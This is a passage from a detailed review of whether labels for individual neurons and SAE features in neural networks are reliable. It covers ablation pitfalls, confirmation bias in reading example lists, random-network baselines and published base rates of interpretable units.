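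Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise this history by saying that neurons with a single meaning turned out to damage performance and to be leftovers from early training. That summary is too strong because it leaves out the last layers and equates class selectivity with having a single meaning. A curve detector responds to curves in clocks, wheels and bowls, so it may score low on class selectivity even if its label is perfect. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had not measured selectivity for features, and the later experiments with class selectivity did not measure it either.

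Results from language models are also mixed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on six models that removed the neurons most selective for particular tasks. Removing language neurons disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 percent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 percent. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identifies 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary prose from AI-generated text, and reports that removing them often made the model's writing more literary. Some of these neurons may therefore make the model's writing less literary.

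### The limits of removal tests

Removing a neuron may have little effect because other neurons do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos point out that a property copied across several neurons could be vital to a network even if the network can lose any one of those neurons. They add that a removal test shows only what happens to a network that was trained with the neuron in place, not whether the network needed to learn such a neuron.

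Other parts of the network can also hide the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of the core's signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and found that another component's contribution E to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

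E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly it depends on the core. For 52 of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, γ was negative, so these components oppose the verdict less as the core's signal weakens. Removing the core therefore causes a smaller loss than the core's usual contribution. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Despite those clear labels, some had no effect on the verdict in the unaltered model and others opposed it.

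A large effect can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. However, replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because their activations hardly varied between questions. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model depended on whatever the question was, so the 27 percent drop is not good evidence that these neurons hold knowledge about capitals.

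Yavuz was responding to a modern example of hand-picked neurons from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in a language model. Removing them changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, but built similar 12-neuron groups in three smaller models by copying in activations from a simpler question, and then tried every subset. In one of these models, four neurons were enough to make it prefer "Simba". The full group switched the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of them it contained two subsets with no neurons in common that could each switch the answer alone. A group that passes a removal test may therefore include neurons that the effect doesn't need, and the test cannot show that no other group would work.

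## The case that a coherent list of examples is weak evidence

Drawing neurons at random would stop researchers from showing only the clean ones, but someone would still have to read each neuron's examples and decide what they have in common. The more radical objection to published labels is that people who look at a few examples tend to settle on an idea quickly, check it in ways that could not prove it wrong, and grow confident in it. Psychologists documented this habit decades before anyone labelled a neuron from its examples.

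### Wason's number task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them the numbers followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident.

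The rule was "numbers in increasing order". Most students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up in twos, then tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and got a yes every time. Only six students announced the right rule first. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, after trying fewer than four sets on average, and 15 of them had tried no sets that conflicted with their stated reasons. The six successful students tried eight sets on average, and those sets tended to conflict with their stated reasons more often than fit them.

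After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, about half of the next number sets they tried still fitted it. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that the middle number was the average of the outer two. After hearing that this was wrong, the student later announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third. Wason compared this to magic, where people can always blame a failed spell on a mistake in its wording.

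Ten of the 22 people found the right rule on their second attempt, so being told that a guess is wrong helps. Someone labeling a neuron from a list of examples never gets this feedback, because nobody knows the right label in advance.

### Labels that exemplars cannot refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought that "positive test strategy" was a better name than "confirmation bias" for what the students did. People using this strategy check cases that they expect or know to have a property. This often works well. It failed in Wason's task because the true rule was that the numbers go up, and every set that goes up in twos fits that rule, so no set that fitted the students' guess could show that it was wrong. If the true rule had been narrower than the guess, say "consecutive even numbers", the same students might soon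 have tried 1, 3, 5 and been told that it didn't fit.

Every text on a list of exemplars activates the neuron, so a text on the list can count against a label only by failing to fit it. A text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron would also show that the label is wrong, but no such text can appear on the list. Exemplars can therefore show that a label is too narrow, but not that it is too broad.

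Klayman and Ha worked out when positive tests are a good choice. In terms of neurons, let T be the texts that activate the neuron and H the texts that fit the label. The label can go wrong at two rates:

miss rate = P(not H | T)

false-positive rate = P(not T | H)

Exemplars reveal only misses (inputs where the neuron fires but the label doesn't fit), not false positives (inputs where the label fits but the neuron doesn't fire). If the label fits as many inputs as the neuron fires on, the two error rates are equal, because both sets contain the same overlap and so have equally large remainders. A label with many false positives would then also have many misses, which exemplars would expose. Klayman and Ha considered this situation common, since people usually have some idea how widespread the thing they are trying to explain is. But a list of exemplars doesn't show how often the neuron fires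 or how often the label would fit.

Suppose that a neuron fires on 1 text in 1,000, and that its label, "public transport", fits 1 text in 100, including every text that makes the neuron fire. Four kinds of test then have very different chances of refuting the label:

| Test | Chance of refuting the label |
|---|---|
| Take an exemplar and check whether the label fits | 0 |
| Take a text that fits the label and check whether the neuron fires | 90 percent |
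| Take a text that leaves the neuron silent and check whether the label fits | 0.9 percent |
| Take a text that does not fit the label and check whether the neuron fires | 0 |

A neuron labelled "public transport" might not respond to nine in ten texts on the subject, yet a list of a thousand examples could contain no exception to the label, because the list includes only texts that activate the neuron. The label "third-person singular verbs" was too broad in the same way for a unit that responded to "Hates" in film titles.

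Klayman and Ha also describe a version of Wason's task that people found much easier. Participants heard that each set was "DAX" or "MED" instead of hearing yes or no, where DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else. They tried even fewer sets that they expected to fail, but they treated MED as a second rule to discover, and that led them to the answer. People who label neurons usually see only the equivalent of the DAX examples.

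### Making the label fit

When an exemplar doesn't fit, the reader can broaden the label. "Late trains" becomes "transport", then "travel", then "everyday arrangements", each fitting the list better than the last. At the extreme, the label "text" fits every exemplar of every neuron in a language model. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, Nickerson (1998) discusses mind readers who exploit the same weakness by describing a client's character in terms that are true of almost everyone. The client notices what fits but doesn't ask whether someone could have given an equally accurate description without reading minds.

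The reader can also keep the label and dismiss an exemplar that doesn't fit. Nickerson reports that people tend to discredit evidence against their beliefs or explain it away, as gamblers do with their losses. Someone labelling neurons can plausibly say that the neuron is noisy, or that it is polysemantic and the odd exemplar belongs to another of its meanings. Many neurons are polysemantic, so the second excuse is often true, which makes it hard to tell when a reader is misusing it.

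Honest people with no stake in the answer can still show confirmation bias. Nickerson uses the term mainly for selectivity that people are unaware of, and he includes cases where they have no reason to prefer one answer. In one experiment he describes, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. Those who believed she came from a privileged background rated her performance above her grade level, and those who believed the opposite rated it below. Similarly, a reader who already has a label in mind for a neuron may well see a list of examples as fitting that label.

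Nickerson relates many of these errors to the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence D supports a hypothesis H:

likelihood ratio = P(D | H) / P(D | not H)

The strength of a coherent list as evidence for a neuron's label depends on how often right and wrong labels each produce such lists, but people tend to consider only the right labels. Suppose right labels produce coherent lists 95 percent of the time. If wrong labels do so 5 percent of the time, a coherent list is 19 times as likely under a right label as under a wrong one, and a label that started with an even chance of being right now has a 95 percent chance. If wrong labels produce coherent lists half the time, the ratio is 1.9 and the chance rises only to 66 percent. The reader sees the same list in both cases, so they cannot judge from its coherence alone how much to believe the label.

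### Patterns in nothing

The word "apophenia" comes from "apophany", a term the German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad introduced in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes his model, in which a patient first goes through a phase of mounting tension and dread. An apophany may follow, in which a delusional meaning comes to the patient as an "aha" experience that relieves the dread. "Apophenia" no longer implies illness, but the sense of sudden understanding is no better as evidence in healthy people.

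Nickerson gives the example of Charles Smyth, who studied the Great Pyramid in the nineteenth century. Smyth found that the pyramid's base was 365 times the width of one of its casing stones, matching the days in a year, and went on to find many more such matches. The writer Martin Gardner argued that a complicated structure offers so many lengths to compare that a patient person is bound to find interesting numbers.

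A coherent list of examples is weaker evidence when the pattern they share is less specific. Suppose a reader can think of 10,000 descriptions, each true of half of all texts. Even if ten texts are unrelated, about ten of those descriptions will fit all of them, since 10,000 × 0.5¹⁰ is roughly 10. "Formal tone" or "mentions a problem" could easily be one of these descriptions. If each description is true of only 1 text in 1,000, the expected number of chance fits is 10,000 × 0.001¹⁰, which is effectively zero.

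The sceptics' argument is weaker against specific labels. If ten unrelated documents that activate a neuron all mention ferries, that is strong evidence that its activation has something to do with ferries. It is much weaker evidence of what the connection is, because the neuron might respond to ferries, timetables, harbours or the word "pier".

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found small regions of the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content. The team had tested many such regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

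*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that interpretability has a similar but harder problem. It uses "dead salmon" for a case where a full analysis of a system that lacks the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. To produce one, the researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDB film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. They tested each layer's principal components (the weighted combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most) for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some passed the usual 5 percent threshold, as about one in 20 unrelated components would. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance.

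Nobody read examples in this demonstration, so it is only indirect evidence about labels. But the paper cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable SAE features in language models with random weights.

The correlations are the easy case, since a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes them. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes for sentiment on every layer of the ordinary, trained BERT and on 100 copies with fresh random weights. They then calculated

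p = (1 + k) / (100 + 1)

where k is the number of random networks whose probe did at least as well as the trained network's. At the 5 percent threshold, a layer passes only if no more than four random networks match it. Every trained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers were pulling ahead.

Correcting for multiple comparisons could not have caught this, because the random networks' advantage over guesswork was real. More data would only have made it more statistically significant.

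The same limit applies to reading more exemplars. Asking for 22 matching examples instead of ten guards against labels that fit by chance if a bad label could fail on each new example. The "public transport" label in the table above cannot fail on any exemplar, so it would still fit however many were read.

### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failures that researchers often lump together. Each has a counterpart in labelling neurons:

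| Failure | What goes wrong | Counterpart for a neuron's label |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests | Another dataset would have suggested another label |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits badly | A single phrase has to cover a neuron for cats and cars |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Public transport" and "delays" both fit all five sentences |
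| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure one thing and report another | The exemplars share a topic, and the researcher reports that the network uses the neuron to detect it |

The small demonstration with random BERT involved both estimation error and a mismatch, since a probe's success shows only that sentiment can be extracted from the activations. Ordinary statistics addresses estimation error, and comparison with random networks addresses much of the mismatch. The researchers consider non-identifiability the deeper problem because better uncertainty estimates do not remove it.

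An explanation can be treated as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. It is identifiable if it alone has the lowest average error on the chosen questions. Where perfect answers are possible, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that get everything right. Someone who reads exemplars sees only texts on which the neuron fires, and a very large set of labels fits that evidence. Finding that the neuron is silent on "The tram was clean and almost empty" would rule out "public transport", "travel" and "text" together.

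The researchers accept that it is reasonable to prefer the simplest label that fits, but point out that this doesn't always leave only one label. For example, "public transport" and "delays" are about equally simple.

### What a random network passes on

The comparison with the salmon is inexact in one respect, because a network with random weights does process its input and passes on much of the input's structure. The photographs had no effect on the dead fish's brain, so any pattern in the scan was noise.

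*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on parts of speech. Probes on random networks identified them so well that only the middle layers of trained BERT did significantly better. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers contain no grammatical information. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, and it remains after passing through random layers. Even a random embedding gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn which lists belong to nouns.

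Another experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from how a small language model, Pythia-160M, represented their names. The researchers kept the model's trained embeddings but randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent by the last random layer, whereas the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. The difference between the final trained and random layers was highly statistically significant, so the trained layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guesswork would suggest.

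Image networks show the same effect. Leavitt and Morcos describe a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. When researchers randomised the network's weights, many of the methods still produced nearly identical maps, which often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The maps showed real edges in the photographs but were poor evidence about the network.

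A random direction can have meaningful exemplars if the embeddings of a few related words happen to line up with it. Its top sentences will then contain those words, and a reader who labels it accordingly has described it correctly, but would be wrong to credit the pattern to training. A coherent list from a random network therefore doesn't prove that the reader imagined the pattern (apophenia). Still, if untrained networks often yield equally coherent lists, coherence is weak evidence that training produced a unit with that meaning.

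### What "this neuron means X" claims

Someone who says "this neuron means X" can be making several claims at once. They may mean only that the neuron activates most strongly on inputs with X, which a list of examples can support well if X is specific. Usually they also suggest that the neuron fires on X in general and on little else, and researchers need inputs outside the list to test that. If they imply that the network learned to detect X, researchers need a comparison with untrained networks.

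Most readers will also take it to mean that the network uses the neuron for X. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, insist on separating the information present in a system from the information it uses. They give the example of human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

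Removing a neuron helps show whether it is used, but this test can mislead in brains as in networks. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanently damaging the region disrupted it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had also disturbed downstream circuits. Several accounts of what a neuron does may also predict the same effect from removing it.

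Sceptics and defenders of hand-picked neurons disagree less on this point than their rhetoric suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because exploration is meant to generate hypotheses, and Olah and colleagues wanted labels to lead to predictions that could fail. The two sides disagree about labels that nobody has tested in this way. A defender can still call these labels reasonable first guesses. The sceptic's answer is that readers can't know how often such guesses are right until someone measures how often wrong labels look just as good.

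## How many neurons have no clear meaning

A gallery of example neurons leaves out the base rate, which is the share of all neurons that meet a stated standard of clarity. Estimating the base rate from a count of clear neurons requires knowing how many neurons the researcher inspected and what standard they applied.

In 2023, OpenAI labelled 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the labels matched the real activations with a correlation of 0.8 or higher for more than 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, though a lower threshold would have included more.

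To estimate what share of neurons have no clear meaning, researchers have to draw neurons at random and rate every one they draw. Hand-picked neurons don't give that share, even when the total is known. For example, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons from their circuit of 257 for a diagram, but they did not rate the rest as unclear.

### Figures from 2026

The most recent figures suggest that a short label describes few of the neurons in small, ordinary language models well. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) drew 100 random neurons from each of four models trained on children's stories. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the examples that activated it most, then used only that description to predict which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of the texts did, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time.

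| Model | Average accuracy (percent) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow layers | 56.5 | 51 to 61 |
| Ordinary, layers 4 times as wide | 60.5 | 55 to 65 |
| Ordinary, layers 32 times as wide | 66.7 | 61 to 72 |
| Sparse, layers 32 times as wide | 86.6 | 82 to 91 |

In the sparse model, only the eight most active of a layer's 8,192 neurons can fire on any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

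These are average accuracies, so they don't directly give the share of clear neurons. For a rough conversion, suppose that each neuron has either a perfect description or a useless one. If a is the average accuracy and g is the accuracy from guessing, the share c with perfect descriptions is

c = (a − g) / (1 − g)

With g at 50 percent, the estimated share of neurons with perfect descriptions is 73 percent in the sparse model and 21 percent in the ordinary model that predicts text equally well (the second row). Many real descriptions are partly right, so the ordinary model's true share is probably below 21 percent.

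Korznikov and colleagues also read the examples for 20 random neurons from the sparse model and found a specific meaning in all 20. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be as low as 83 percent. They didn't report doing the same for the ordinary models, so it is hard to tell how many of those neurons would have looked clear to them.

The share of SAE features with a clear meaning can also be low. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested features from a model that predicts protein structure. In each trial, they gave a language model four stretches of protein that activate a feature and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right in at least half of the trials, compared with a fifth by guessing. Of 141 features, 17 (12 percent) passed.

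That 12 percent applies only to features that fire fairly rarely, a group the researchers chose after an earlier sample had given a null result. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, also passed 16 of the same 17 features, so the figure is mostly a count of features that favour particular amino acids.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed participants images that strongly activate an SAE feature, then asked them to click on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to fire. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median scores for six image models ran from 71 to 86. The researchers had chosen the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction on each of 559 images. Randomly chosen features might have scored lower.

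Participants also described features in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, which came last both on the clicking test and on how well people's descriptions matched each other. Raters' confidence would therefore be a poor basis for estimating how many features have no clear meaning.

### Anthropic's ratings of 660 neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had people rate neurons in much larger language models to test whether a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, would make neurons easier to understand. They trained an ordinary and a modified model at each of five sizes, from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), and drew 60 random neurons from each model. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model with only part of the modification. Of the 660 neurons, 300 came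 from ordinary models.

The raters were some of the paper's authors. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages with the neuron's activations highlighted in shades of red, and spent one to two minutes looking for a theme. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. The neurons came in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one belonged to.

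"Softmax Linear Units" reports that, in models of up to 40 layers, evaluators judged about 35 percent of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and about 60 percent in modified ones. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. So about two thirds of the neurons in ordinary models failed a test that required only a plausible theme among the examples that activated them most strongly.

With 60 neurons per model, chance alone can move these figures a good deal. Suppose that 21 of the 60 pass, which is 35 percent. If p is the true share in the model, the values of p that fit this result at the usual 95 percent level satisfy

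|0.35 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 60)

The intervals run from about 24 to 48 percent. For all 300 ordinary neurons together, the interval narrows to about 30 to 41 percent. The gap at 64 layers is about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce.

The raters differed by more than that. One judged about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons interpretable, and the other two about 40 percent. When they discussed the finished ratings, the first rater seemed to have a stricter standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations. Rating thousands more neurons would narrow the statistical interval but would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what should count as clear.

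Elhage and colleagues also expected raters to make errors in both directions. A rater with two minutes can miss a simple rule, or settle on one that further checks would refute. The raters saw few counterexamples, because text that fitted a theme without activating the neuron appeared only if one of the chosen passages happened to contain it.

### Weaker activations

Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about this measure. The top examples show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning at weaker activations too, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations clear.

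The raters looked only at strong activations, which especially affects the improvement from 35 to 60 percent. The softmax linear unit shrinks patterns that are spread over many neurons, and a later step in the network can scale them back up. Some meanings may therefore have moved into weak activations. The 35 percent figure for ordinary models is less affected, but it also describes only strong activations.

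*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a later Anthropic study, examined the whole range of activations for the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model and for the features of an SAE trained on those neurons. For each neuron or feature, the researchers divided the range from zero to the maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples evenly from them. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored each interval against the best overall hypothesis for the unit, without knowing whether the unit was a neuron or a feature. The scores reflected how confident he was in the hypothesis, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the unit's effect on the model's output.

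Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 units. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this very subjective. The median score was 12 for feature intervals but 0 for neurons, and a score of 0 meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. One neuron in the model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

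The median describes only the middle neuron, and it would still be 0 if a third of the neurons were perfectly clear. The model, the rater and the scoring had also changed. These numbers therefore don't show that the base rate falls sharply once raters look at weak activations.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) offers a closer comparison for image networks. The researchers split each unit's activations into five ranges by strength. For each range, an algorithm found the combination of up to three concepts that best matched the parts of the images where the unit was active. The researchers then judged by hand whether the concepts were related for each of 128 random units. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths, so they counted it as polysemantic. Another matched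 streets in increasingly specific settings, which they treated as specialisation.

La Rosa and colleagues extended Mu and Andreas's method to more of the activation range and found about 85 percent of the units polysemantic. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent when they considered only the highest activations. The share of units with a single meaning is therefore either 69 percent or about 15 percent, depending on how much of the range counts. Different people made the two sets of judgements, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that theirs are subjective and only an indication, but a difference of 54 points is too large to be explained by sampling.

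### Testing people instead of asking them

A rater who says a neuron has a clear meaning may be mistaken, so some researchers test whether people can predict what the neuron will do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports such a test on 767 units from nine image models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more.

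At least 63 people took part for each model, about 30 people saw each unit, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. When the examples were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model.

The two new images in that test were the easiest possible because they came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, starting around the 99th percentile of activation. Even this small change lowered accuracy sharply, and the units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. The activations tapered off smoothly, so the researchers saw no sign that the harder images came from a separate mode of behaviour.

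People who understand nothing about a unit still get half the answers right by guessing, so an accuracy of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of the units are clear. Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, above the 50 percent expected from guessing. They could rule out one option by working out what the unit does not respond to, for instance when the weak examples all have something in common.

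The formula for converting accuracy into a share of clear units then gives quite different answers:

| Model | Accuracy | Share clear if guessing gives 50 percent | Share clear with the measured floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83 percent | 66 percent | about 57 percent |
| ViT-B/32 | 80 percent | 60 percent | about 57 percent |

ResNet-50's apparent lead disappears. Colin and colleagues simply subtracted the floor from the accuracy, which put ViT-B/32 ahead. The 57 percent is a high estimate because it comes from the easiest images and assumes that people understand a unit completely or not at all.

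Tests like this are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with the human results. A gallery leaves out very unclear units, but according to Colin and colleagues, the measure showed that image models differ mainly in how many of these units they have.

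### Neurons that never enter the count

Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with real brains. Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 2005 that the standard account of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, rested on a biased sample of its neurons. Electrodes pick up large, active cells more easily than small or quiet ones. Experimenters also tended to search for cells that responded to their prepared stimuli, such as bars of light, and to move on from cells that did not. The resulting account could describe the recorded cells correctly but the rest poorly.

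Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so they avoid the sampling bias that electrodes can introduce, but they can still bias the sample by choosing which units to leave out. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 of their SAE's 4,096 features because they never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 because they fired on fewer than one in a million. This was reasonable, since a feature that never fires has no examples to read. But if 80 percent of the remaining features were clear and none of the excluded ones were, only 71 percent of all the SAE's features would be clear.

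The estimate also depends on how units are sampled. Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because image models usually have more units in their later layers. This weights every layer equally, which is useful for comparing layers, but the resulting average is not the share of all units in the network that lack a clear meaning.

### What moves the figure

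The definition of "clear" probably moves the base rate more than anything else:

| Units | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|
| 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 | The label predicts activations with a correlation of at least 0.8 | about 0.3 percent |
| 141 SAE features in a protein model | A language model finds the odd one out in at least half the trials | 12 percent |
| 128 units in an image model | Related concepts at all activation strengths | about 15 percent |
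| 300 neurons in ordinary language models | One rule explains 80 percent of the strongest firings | about 35 percent |
| Image units studied by Mu and Andreas | Related concepts at the highest activations | 69 percent |

The networks differ as well, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the standard. But anyone who wanted to call neurons mostly clear or mostly unclear could cherry-pick a published base rate to support it. Automated standards leave just as much room for cherry-picking. *PURE* (2024) reports that clustering the top images for each of 2,048 neurons into two groups markedly improved visual similarity for only a few hundred neurons. By that measure, most neurons in the layer look fairly clear, but the measure covers only their top images.

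Researchers can also get a different figure by choosing another layer, and no rule about depth seems to hold for all networks. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers of InceptionV1, while first-layer neurons in language models are often extremely polysemantic. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also reports more polysemantic units in the later of two layers of an image network. Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong trend in seven of their nine models. In the other two, which were trained on very large collections of captioned images, people understood later layers better.

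The evidence on model size is mixed. Elhage and colleagues' figure for ordinary models hardly changed between 1 layer and 64. Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger image models and larger training sets did not improve results, and that the newest models did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Yet *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports large differences between common image models, with lower scores for vision transformers and for smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. The choice of test may explain part of the conflict, because a test that people can often pass by elimination will make models look more alike than they are.

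Giving raters more time per neuron could push the figure either way, because they would find meanings in some neurons that had looked like noise and discover that some neat labels were wrong. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in their largest model might stand for more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would be less likely to recognise in two minutes. If so, the share of neurons rated meaningful in a two-minute test could fall as models grow, even if the neurons are just as meaningful.

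### When nobody finds a label

Elhage and colleagues' raters found no single theme in one or two minutes for 65 percent of neurons, which does not show that those neurons have no meaning. The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, for example, would have counted as unclear until someone thought of the right description.

A faulty test can make units with a clear meaning look meaningless. Jedryszek and Crook checked their odd-one-out test on 20 controls, each with a known link to an amino acid. At first they let the language model write only 16 tokens per answer, and it got 17 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. When they allowed 512 tokens, it got 97 percent. Without the controls, they might have concluded that hardly any features in the protein model had a recognisable pattern.

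Even with the longer answers, the test missed at least one feature whose meaning the researchers could confirm. The language model found the odd one out in only 42 percent of that feature's trials, below the pass mark of 50 percent. But when the researchers checked the feature's label against a database of known proteins, they found that the feature fired disproportionately at zinc-binding sites.

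Raters may also miss meanings that show up only in a feature's effect on the model's output. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes features whose activating texts have no apparent pattern but whose effect on the output is easy to describe, such as making a particular word more likely. Someone who sees only the texts will probably call such a feature unclear, so the labelling model in that study is also given the effect on the output. It can return "Uninterpretable" if neither has a consistent pattern. This option is important for measuring base rates, because a labeller that must always produce a label will make every unit look as if it has a clear meaning.

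Many unlabelled neurons probably have too many meanings for one label. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary, narrower layers to imitate those of their sparse model, whose neurons are mostly easy to describe. Each neuron in the narrower layers mixed about 150 of the sparse model's neurons. Such a neuron has no single theme for a rater to find, but it still responds to specific things.

The 35 percent of neurons that passed are uncertain too. Elhage and colleagues did not mix in example lists from units known to have no single meaning, so we can't tell from their ratings how many neurons passed because the rater saw a pattern that wasn't there.

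## How often readers find patterns in comparison lists

Defenders and sceptics also disagree about how much a coherent list of examples reveals about a neuron. To measure this, researchers need to count how often readers also find patterns in comparison lists, whose examples are chosen without reference to any neuron.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in the last feature layer of image classifiers. They listed the images that activated each neuron or direction most strongly and could not tell the two kinds of list apart, because the images in both seemed to share visual themes. They concluded that meaning lies in the layer's whole space of activations more than in its individual neurons. If so, a neuron whose top images share a clear theme is not unusual, because the same would be true of almost any direction.

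### Rotating a layer

Szegedy and colleagues judged this by eye. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they took the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent and calculated the overlap with each concept:

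overlap = (area with both strong activation and the concept) / (area with either)

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the overlap was above 0.04.

They then rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet, replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. Rotation loses no information. When the researchers retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7 percent accuracy with the rotated layer and 51.9 percent with the original. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. In this network, at least, single neurons matched human concepts much better than random directions did.

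The top images did not always show the difference. For example, the best rotated direction for heads had top images that looked highly consistent, but it overlapped less with heads across the whole dataset than the best neuron did. Suppose a direction fires strongly only on heads, but on just a thirtieth of the area that heads cover. Every top image will show a head, yet the overlap is 1/30, or about 0.033, which fails the test. The label "heads" is too broad for such a direction, but the top images cannot reveal that error.

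### Ten sentences at a time

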